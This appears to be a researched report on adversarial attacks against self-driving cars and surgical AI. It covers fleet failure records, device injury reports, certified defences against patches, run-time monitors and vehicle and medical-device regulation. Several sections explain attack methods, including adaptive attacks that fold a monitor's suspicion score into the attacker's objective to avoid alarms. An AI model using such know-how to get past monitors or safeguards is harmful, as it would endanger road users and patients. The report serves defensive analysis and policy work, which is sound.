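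The dates in the table show that five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven made a similar mistake on another. This is a mild form of the shared failure that critics fear, and it happened without an attacker. The filing doesn't record whether the cars in each group met the same signs and cones, although this would be the simplest explanation.

This is consistent with the crash figures. A self-driving fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that a learner driver wouldn't, because most of those mistakes don't cause a crash.

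### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The most detailed public record of problems with AI in surgery concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning feature to it in 2021. A Reuters investigation published in February 2026 examined what followed. The full text appears in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

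The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years the system was on the market before the change. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Reportedly, fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, another patient had a puncture in the base of the skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

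The rise from eight to 100 looks damning, but the number of reports depends on three things:

R = N × p × r

N is the number of operations, p is the chance that something goes wrong in one of them, and r is the share of problems that somebody reports. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, or roughly nine times as many. If surgeons used the system three times as often, and people became three times as likely to report a problem, the count would rise ninefold with no change in p. Nobody has published N, and r may well have risen once lawyers took an interest. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of a single incident, while many problems are never reported to it. The reports therefore can't establish whether the new software harmed anyone.

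Even a proven rise in p would not show which part of the software was responsible. The learned feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged injuries concern the position of the instrument, which navigation systems calculate largely by geometry. A poor match between the scan and the patient's head could shift the displayed tip by several millimetres even if the trained network made no errors. But an update can also break something that used to work, and one of the lawsuits makes roughly that claim when it calls the product "arguably safer" before the change.

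Both patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the device. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps much of the evidence private. The same surgeon performed both operations and had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device.

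Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the device or its AI to any injury. Integra is right about what the reports show. Its claim about the evidence would be more convincing if it published the number of operations performed with each version of the software and logs comparing the instrument's position on the screen with its real position.

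### Recalls of other medical devices with AI

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of products that use AI. Only 115, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern either the AI or a hardware fault such as a broken cable.

The number of failures attributed to a device can fall considerably after investigation. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one, and that some of the other reports stemmed from problems displaying the data. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

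Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, because someone has accepted that the product needs correcting. In a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised devices with AI to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, which according to Tuoi Tre News is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

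That is a reason to think that some of these products reach hospitals before their makers have tested them enough. It doesn't measure harm, since a recall can concern a labelling error, and it doesn't separate the learned part of a device from the rest. The letter also covers many medical devices that aren't used in surgery.

A former employee told Reuters that some FDA scientists used to try to "break" the models in devices under review by testing them in varied clinical situations. The unit that did much of this work lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. That left fewer people to find weaknesses before a device went on sale, whether or not anyone meant to exploit them.

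### The missing attacks

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious physical adversarial attack injuring a road user or a patient. Where Waymo or the investigators have explained the failures above, they cite prediction software, a remote worker's answer, or trouble recognising roadworks.

This absence is evidence, though weaker than it sounds, because few people are in a position to notice an attack. Federal crash reports are filed only after a crash, so there would be none if a driverless car ran an altered stop sign at an empty junction. The school-bus violations came to light partly because buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, and few stop signs have one. In the car's log, an attack would look much like an ordinary missed sign, such as the closure signs that six Waymo cars drove past in Phoenix. Somebody would have to suspect tampering and examine the sign or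 the recording. In a Level 2 car, the driver might brake and then forget about it.

A large attack on a robotaxi fleet would be harder to miss. Waymo found the first of its school-bus failures through its own monitoring, without a citation, and it would quickly notice a series of cars making errors at one junction. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has fooled many of Waymo's cars at one place for long, but it is weak evidence about single incidents or privately owned cars.

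People have interfered with robotaxis in much simpler ways than adversarial examples. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car until someone removed it. The cone was a real obstruction, and the car responded by staying put. A crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo taxi in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. In 2025, a prankster sent 50 Waymos to one street using only the ordering app.

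The people who put cones on taxis wanted an audience, and a stranded taxi with a cone on it makes a better photograph than a sign that only a neural network misreads.

### Whether an attacker would bother

*Motivating the Rules of the Game* argued in 2018 that anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it down. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued more broadly that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tricks and seldom the calculations common in research papers. In one of their examples, phishers got fake web pages past a trained detector with changes such as distorting a company's logo.

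Phishers don't bother to compute gradients, and a vandal who alters a road sign probably has even less reason to. A phisher can put up a thousand pages, see within hours which ones get through, and make money from them. The vandal has no clear profit to gain and may never learn whether the altered sign worked.

An attacker might alter a road sign rather than remove it for two reasons. The alteration may go unnoticed, which matters little to a protester but a good deal to someone who wants to cause an injury without being caught. An altered sign could also target only cars that run a particular AI model, whereas a missing sign endangers every driver who passes.

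The second reply is that one attack design can work against a whole fleet. Waymo's record supports this, since several of its cars often made the same mistake on the same day. The record also suggests that such an attack would work only for a limited time. Waymo finished updating its cars 56 days after its first known school-bus failure, so an attacker who found a comparable weakness might have weeks to use it, and each success would give the company another recording to learn from. A carmaker whose customers own the cars may take much longer, or leave older cars unfixed, as happened with the Teslas that McAfee tested.

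The events of 2026 support the third reply, deniability, more than the others. When cars enter work zones without being attacked, investigators will reasonably blame the software first, so they could mistake a real attack for an ordinary failure. Marks on a sign can also pass for graffiti. An attack would be harder to disguise in a fleet that almost never made such mistakes, so ordinary reliability helps security here, even though it is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

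The argument that attackers have easier means is even stronger in an operating room, because anyone able to tamper with an instrument or a camera is already close enough to harm the patient directly. The main advantage a tampered image could offer is deniability, and the TruDi cases suggest that this advantage might be large. Years after those operations, the courts have not settled whether the software played any part, and nobody has alleged sabotage.

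Attackers have easier ways to cause harm, which probably explains why the record contains no adversarial attacks so far. This explanation is less useful for predicting future attacks, because an adversarial attack can itself be easy when a system has a weakness as simple as the one McAfee found. An attacker can then fool the system without computing anything.

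## How well defences work

Researchers can evaluate a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. If the best attack so far fools the defended model on 20% of images, the model is robust on at most 80% of them, and a better attack may lower that figure. Researchers can also prove that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output. A proof that covers 60% of the images guarantees that the model is robust on at least that share against any current or future attack within the limit.

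### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. They look for the model parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss L is high when the model is wrong, so the inner maximum is the attacker's best change and the outer minimum is the engineer's response to it. For each image in a batch, the computer uses the model's gradient to change the image in several small steps that increase the loss, keeping the total change within ε. It then adjusts the model to label the changed images correctly. It repeats the search for every batch because the adjusted model has different weaknesses. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

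In June 2026, medical-imaging researchers reported using adversarial training to protect a network that detects faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. Before the training, a white-box attack that optimised its changes succeeded about half the time. Afterwards, it succeeded 7% of the time against classification, or 13% when the training also covered locating the object. The network performed its normal task as well as before.

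The 7% figure doesn't apply to a second, faster attack, which caused errors in up to 75% of cases before the training. Both attacks were digital, so the result doesn't cover stickers, altered objects or projected light. A model trained this way may still fail on changes that are larger than those used in training, or of a different kind.

Results on surgical tasks have been weaker. *GUARDIAN* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial training with image pre-processing for models that recognise what is happening in surgical video. The score for identifying the instrument, the action and its target together rose from 8% to 23.58%, a large improvement that still left the models far from reliable. Training on attacked images also made Jin and colleagues' surgical policy perform much worse when it was not under attack, as described earlier.

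### Randomised smoothing and its radius

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the winning label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than half, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

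R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number, not the largest change to any one number.

The formula comes from the worst case. An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them land where the model gives a different label. The shift does the most damage if the model's labels change at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If a share p of the cloud starts on the correct side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. The correct label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so R equals this distance.

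Suppose the values in an image run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over them, each value moves by

0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017

which is less than half a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 1,200 values, but if it changes each of them by 0.5, its size is

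0.5 × √1,200 ≈ 17

or about 27 times the radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of √3, or about 1.7, and falls outside the guarantee. A certificate against small changes therefore gives no protection against stickers. Adding more noise wouldn't help. To reach a radius of 17 with the same p, σ would have to be about 13.5, and noise that much larger than the whole range from black to white would leave nothing to recognise.

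Smoothing can protect against stickers if the software hides parts of the image instead of adding noise. In one version, the model labels each vertical strip of the image separately, and each label counts as one vote. If the image is 224 pixels wide and a strip 19 pixels wide starts at every pixel, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 50 strips. Moving 50 votes from one label to another changes the gap between them by 100, so no such patch can overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. But a strip shows little of an object, which lowers accuracy. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a leading smoothing method labelled 71.4% of clean images correctly, about ten percentage points fewer than methods that hide only small areas.

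### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents the best-known method of hiding small areas of an image. The method works with any image classifier and assumes that the attacker uses a single patch no larger than a stated size. The patch can be anywhere in the image and contain anything.

The software covers parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. For a patch 5 pixels wide, masks 9 pixels wide can start every 5 pixels. If the patch starts under one mask but extends past its end, the next mask covers the whole patch, because that mask starts at or before the patch's first pixel.

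The software makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask in a different place, and classifies them all. If the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and classifies it again with each of the 36 masks added in turn. It returns the copy's label if all these results match it, and otherwise rejects that label. If it rejects every minority label, it returns the majority label.

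If the classifier would label the unpatched image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the attacker can't make the software return a wrong label. At least one first-round mask hides the patch, so at least one copy gets the correct label and the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label fails in the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy with the hidden patch is in the minority and keeps its correct label under every second mask, so the software returns that label.

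Researchers certify an image by checking all 666 combinations of masks (630 pairs and 36 single masks). This requires a clean image and its correct label, so they can certify a test set but not a picture that a car has just taken. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to provide guarantees for individual images in real-world use.

PatchCleanser was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, against a square patch covering 2% of the image. With the defence, the best model labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% without it. For 62.1% of images, the defence guaranteed a correct label whatever the patch looked like and wherever it was placed. If a stop sign filled the picture, a patch of that size would be a sticker about 11 centimetres wide. The guarantee would not cover several stickers or a poster over the whole sign, both of which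 Eykholt and colleagues used.

### The cost on traffic signs

Road signs are harder to certify than ordinary photographs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. They could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs with normally trained classifiers. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. They could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit images with the smaller of their two networks.

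Training the classifiers on signs partly hidden by pairs of the defence's own masks taught them to use whatever remained visible, and raised the certified share to 60.0% for the better network. That network's accuracy on clean signs was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained network without a defence.

The team also attacked the signs with digital patches, and the defended network labelled 85.7% of them correctly. Its accuracy against the strongest possible patch of that size is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7% on these images. The upper figure is probably too high, because the researchers designed the patches to fool the undefended classifier. With normal training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

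The defence is also slow. The software runs the classifier 36 times per image when the first-round labels agree. If they disagree, a second round can bring the total up to 666. At 30 frames a second, that is between 1,080 and almost 20,000 runs a second for one sign. An attacker might use a patch to force the second round and delay the car's response.

### The best current figures for classifiers

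*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's two-round masking to pictures with several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for pictures with one label. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The table gives results for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture or 2.4% of a traffic-sign picture.

| Method and images | Correct without attack | Certified |
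|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, ImageNet | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, normal training | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, training with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

MRCert's figure is lower, but unlike the others, it can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. This matters because a car can't tell whether the picture it has just taken contains one. PatchCleanser may return the right label for a patched picture, but it can't confirm that the label is safe, because hiding the patch changes the classifier's answer. Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks at once to certify such pictures. Among ImageNet pictures that a real attack had caused the classifier to misread, their method returned and certified the correct label for 24.8%. They also report that neither PatchCURE nor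 the smoothing method could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified share on ImageNet, 75.5%, using one round of masking, but its guarantee seems to have a gap. The software classifies copies of the image, each with a different mask, and exactly six of the masks hide any given patch. If the copies get different labels, the software returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose a patch makes the classifier give the same wrong label to all but one of the copies in which the patch is visible. The correct label then appears seven times, so the software returns the majority label, which is wrong. The single round may not be faster either, since the paper's formula gives 1,176 masked copies per image for these settings.

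### Certificates for detectors

Cars need detectors rather than classifiers, and detectors are harder to certify. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) appears to report the strongest certified results for detectors. Its software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, hiding one side and then the other, which makes 120 runs in all. Whatever the patch's size and shape, some of these runs will usually hide it and leave enough of the object visible to detect. The software adds any objects found in these runs to the detector's normal list, after removing duplicates.

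The two detectors, YOLOR and Swin, ran on sets of photographs covering 20 or 80 kinds of object. The table shows the share of objects that no single patch covering 1% of the image could hide. The defence reduced the detectors' normal performance by only about 1%.

| Position of the patch | YOLOR, 20 kinds | Swin, 20 kinds | YOLOR, 80 kinds | Swin, 80 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
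| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

The last row matters most for road signs, because a sticker on a sign is a patch on the object. In these figures, an object counts as found if the detector's box covers any part of it. In a smaller test with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, the certified share for patches on the object fell to 5.1%.

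These percentages are hard to apply to a road. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1% is 144 pixels wide, while a stop sign 10 metres away is about 125 pixels wide. Such a patch could hide the sign completely, and no detector could then find it. A real sticker would cover much less of the image, but the sign is small too, so a useful test for driving would set the patch's size relative to the sign.

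On a car that remembers signs, one certified frame would be enough to defeat a hiding attack, so even a low certified share could help. But a given sign may be impossible to certify in any frame as the car approaches. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, and because the software adds detections from the masked images, it may give an attacker more chances to make a false object appear.

The team ran the method at 25 frames a second, using 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors. That is close to the speed a car needs, but it takes a lot of computing power for one camera.

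### Several sensors and stored maps

A second type of sensor can help if an attack affects only the first. Suppose an attack succeeds against a camera 80% of the time and against lidar 10% of the time, and the failures are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attack that hides an obstacle must fool both sensors, which happens 8% of the time. An attack that makes a false obstacle appear has to fool only one, which happens 82% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the hiding attack succeeds 82% of the time and the appearing attack 8%. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't protect against both kinds of attack unless the car has another way to decide which sensor is right.

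Sensors may not fail independently either. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printed obstacles that neither a camera nor lidar would detect. Altering an obstacle's shape changed both the camera image and the laser reflections. They reported success rates above 90% against systems that combine the two sensors, and in simulation an industry-grade driving system hit the obstacle in every run. The repeating patterns of Bhupathiraju and colleagues similarly reach both lenses of a stereo camera at once, and the team found that leading defences did not stop them. They propose detecting and suppressing false depths by comparing how well possible matches between the two images fit.

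A learned system may also fail to use a sensor that is working normally. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop simulation. Both combine cameras with other sensors, but the attacks targeted only the cameras. They simulated electromagnetic interference, blur caused by sound, and digitally added ghost objects.

The team scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. When every frame was blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Both networks drove badly even though their other sensors still worked, presumably because they had learned to rely on the cameras. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally better results to a separate safety controller that restricts its commands. Those restrictions also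 made it so slow that it ran out of time on the route even without an attack.

Only the largest drops in score are convincing, because all the tests used one route of 1,130 metres. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the nine interference settings, higher than it scored with no attack, so chance must have affected the scores considerably.

A stored map could also reveal a hidden stop sign. But a car that stops if either the map or the camera shows a sign would still stop for a fake one, and a car that relies only on the map would miss a temporary sign at roadworks. Maps are therefore most useful for permanent features.

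### Monitors that look for inconsistencies

A run-time monitor checks a system's inputs or outputs for signs of trouble while the system is running. Sahu and colleagues built one that compares three overlapping camera views with each other and with the previous frame. It identified all 2,670 attacked frames in the test and raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal ones. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

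But the team had trained the monitor on the same three attacks. Methods that looked for unusual images without training on the attacks could detect the blur, but not the other two. The monitor raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal frames, but by the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% per frame, or about one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

Consistency checks are better suited to detecting tampering with a sensor than tampering with a scene. Interference may disturb only one camera or one frame, but a sticker appears to every camera that has it in view, and it grows smoothly in the image as the car approaches, just as a genuine marking would. A monitor could still detect a label that suddenly changed from "stop sign" to nothing, but if the model had misread the sign from the start, there would be no change to detect.

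Certified detection monitors are proven to give a warning when a patch causes an error, but they don't recover the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple rule with a stricter one on ImageNet, using patches covering 2% of the image. The simple rule gives a warning if hiding any part of the picture changes the label. The stricter rule also gives one if the classifier's confidence falls too low.

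| Rule | Correctly labelled and certified | False warnings on correctly labelled clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| Label changes or confidence is low | 82.0% | 48.6% |

The stricter rule certified nearly all the images that the classifier could label correctly, but it gave false warnings on almost half of them. When the team carried out real attacks, the stricter rule caught every harmful patch on 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the simple one. Many images without a certificate were therefore actually vulnerable. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also identifies frequent use of a fallback as the main drawback of certified detection.

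### Why adaptive attacks break defences

Researchers often test a new defence against attacks that existed before it. An adaptive attacker designs the attack after studying the defence, much as a burglar chooses tools after seeing the lock. If a monitor gives each image a suspicion score D, the attacker can include that score in the search and minimise

L(f(x + δ), target) + λD(x + δ)

The first part of the attacker's objective pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen output, the second keeps the monitor from raising an alarm, and λ sets their relative weight. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods with attacks tailored to those defences.

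Other defences seem strong because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. Rounding each pixel value, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack has no direction to follow. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average over many random changes, as in expectation over transformation. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on obstructing the gradient. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

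An adaptive attacker may choose a method that the defence handles badly. For instance, an attacker who knew that Jin and colleagues' surgical policy used JPEG compression would choose the generator over the fixed pattern.

Sahu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on their monitor. They argue that such attacks would be difficult because they require very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic waves in a noisy environment. This is a reasonable point about physical attacks, and an outsider may also struggle to learn which defence a car uses. But an attacker could buy one car and spend months studying its defence.

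A valid certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, because the proof covers every change within the limit. An adaptive attacker therefore goes outside the limit, with a larger patch, a second patch or a projector. The proof can't establish what people can do to a real sign, so engineers have to justify the limit on that basis separately.

### Stopping a car and handing over a needle

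An alarm is useful only if the machine can then do something safe. In a car, the obvious fallback is to slow down and stop, preferably away from traffic. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller with precomputed actions such as safe parking, but leave this to future work. The backup must not depend on the sensor under attack, because a car with blurred cameras can't use them to find a parking place. The car might instead follow a path it computed before the alarm, using lidar or radar to check for obstacles.

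If a car makes a full stop at every alarm, an attacker can stop it just by triggering one. Xiang and colleagues raised this objection to defences that only detect attacks, especially in vehicles with no human to take over. The harm would be smaller if the car slowed down first and stopped only if the alarm remained unresolved. Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h cuts the emergency braking distance from about 12 metres to 3, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. It also doubles the number of frames the camera records per metre, which gives the car more chances to recognise a sign or dismiss a false alarm.

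A surgical robot often can't safely freeze. When a curved needle is halfway through tissue, locking the arm may tear the tissue, opening the gripper may lose the needle, and backing out in a straight line may cut a new path. The safest first response may be to stop following the policy but keep holding the needle with limited force, so that the needle can move slightly with the tissue. If the instrument cuts with an electric current, the robot would also have to switch the current off.

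The surgeon then needs to know what the robot was doing and where the needle is, and a separate video feed can help with this too. At a console, the hand controls must also line up with the instrument before the surgeon takes control, or the arm may jump.

None of the surgical experiments described earlier tested a handover during an attack while an instrument was in living tissue. Researchers could start on artificial tissue by interrupting the policy at random points in a stitch, then measuring how long the surgeon takes to gain control and how far the needle moves in the meantime.

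## What rules require now and what a robustness standard would need

None of the main rules for cars and medical devices appears to limit how often an altered sign or image may cause a dangerous mistake. Some may still require manufacturers to address such attacks, depending on how officials interpret a few definitions.

### Safety cases for automated cars

The newest rule for cars is UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems. A UN forum approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was not yet in force in early December, although UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The treaty behind it gives member countries six months to object, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) started that period on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of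 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN regulation will then bind carmakers in the countries that apply it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among those that use UN regulations, and they accept one another's approvals. The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

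The forum approved a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a different treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Its technical content is much the same, but it doesn't bind a country until that country writes it into national law. A member that decides it cannot adopt the regulation must tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. China has its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which will apply to new models from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Both UN texts start at Level 3, so neither covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

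The UN texts contain few tests with pass marks. A leader of the drafting group explained, in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

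For a stop sign at a junction, the manufacturer might claim that the car always stops where a sign requires it. It could argue that the camera detects the sign in time and that a stored map supplies any sign the camera misses. As evidence, it could offer recordings of 10,000 approaches and a check of how often the map is out of date. An assessor could accept all of this without learning how the car responds to altered signs, because the 10,000 approaches probably included none. To cover altered signs, the safety case would also need to claim that nobody standing beside the road can make the car run the sign, and support that claim with evidence from people who had tried.

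An assessor could reasonably ask for that claim. The regulation requires the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would stop at a sign with a few odd stickers on it, so a car that drove past would not meet that standard. The same comparison might excuse a car that missed a sign with a bag over it. Regulators also check that the manufacturer has analysed reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have published examples of altered stop signs since 2017, so it is hard to call them unforeseeable. A manufacturer could answer that no recorded crash has involved one.

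Assessors may also run their own tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance that lets them base these tests on the claims in the safety case and run some of them outside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the car. An assessor could therefore put an altered sign on a test track, though the summary mentions no requirement to do so.

Proposed guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs accepts several methods of comparing an automated car with a human driver, without presuming that any is better. The manufacturer's choice of method affects how far the comparison accounts for attacks. Attacks barely figure in crash rates, but a comparison of behaviour in particular situations could include an altered sign. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that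 safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. That risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In the organisation's December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated cars, and another 20% somewhat supported one.

### Whether an altered sign is a cyber threat

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cyber security, is in force in the EU. It applies to almost any road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit, the small computer that runs a function such as braking. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The approval authority then tests a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer.

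UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A narrow reading excludes altered signs, because a sticker does not alter any component and the camera records it correctly. A broader reading includes them, because the definition also protects the vehicle's functions and the regulation counts any weakness that a threat can exploit as a vulnerability. A perception model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign has such a weakness.

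An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern servers, wireless links, software updates and stolen data, and the list doesn't mention road signs. The closest entry is tampering with the information that a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. Like a sticker, the magnet leaves the electronics working properly but makes them measure something false. The annex's only countermeasure for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but an attacker can alter a sign without access to the car. For false radio messages, manufacturers must verify that each message is authentic, but a painted sign has no digital signature to check.

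Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another protection where the listed one is insufficient. An approval authority could use these clauses to require tests with altered signs. But a manufacturer that omitted such tests could reasonably defend the omission by showing that it had worked through the whole list. The regulation more clearly covers attacks that send false signals to a sensor, because the list includes interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors".

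### Between the safety standards and the security standards

Engineers also work from technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electronic systems. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI.

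| Standard | A sign faded by the sun | A sign altered on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No, because nothing has malfunctioned | No, for the same reason |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | Not if it counts as a cybersecurity threat, which the standard excludes |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No, because there is no attacker | Only if it counts as a threat to the vehicle's electronic systems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Probably, because the scope covers wrong outputs without limiting their cause |

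An altered sign can therefore go untested even though none of the standards clearly excludes it. A carmaker's safety engineers may treat it as a security matter because somebody altered it on purpose, and the security engineers may hand it back because nobody broke into the car. Each team would be following its own standard. A carmaker can avoid this by making one team responsible for everything that can fool the perception model, whatever the cause.

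ISO/PAS 8800 is the best place for that work, but it doesn't specify how much robustness is enough. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document gives principles for building an argument about each project. ISO lists it as due for revision, and the revision would be a chance to name physical attacks.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025) covers the whole system at Levels 3 and 4. It calls for manufacturers to define which risks they will accept, and a limit on successful attacks would belong in that definition. But it only outlines cybersecurity, and it exempts any system already in use or under development when ISO published the standard.

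### Surgical images under American guidance

The FDA's final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) recommends how to design and label devices with cybersecurity risks and what documents to submit before sale. These recommendations aren't binding, but the guidance also discusses a legally binding provision, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 524B requires manufacturers to plan how they will find and fix weaknesses in devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

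A surgical robot that receives its video over a network would normally fall within section 524B. When Jin and colleagues altered images on their way to a learned policy, they simulated a fairly ordinary cybersecurity problem that has standard defenses, such as encryption. Tampering with the endoscope's lens or lamp is harder to fit within the section, because the robot then receives authentic video of a misleading scene.

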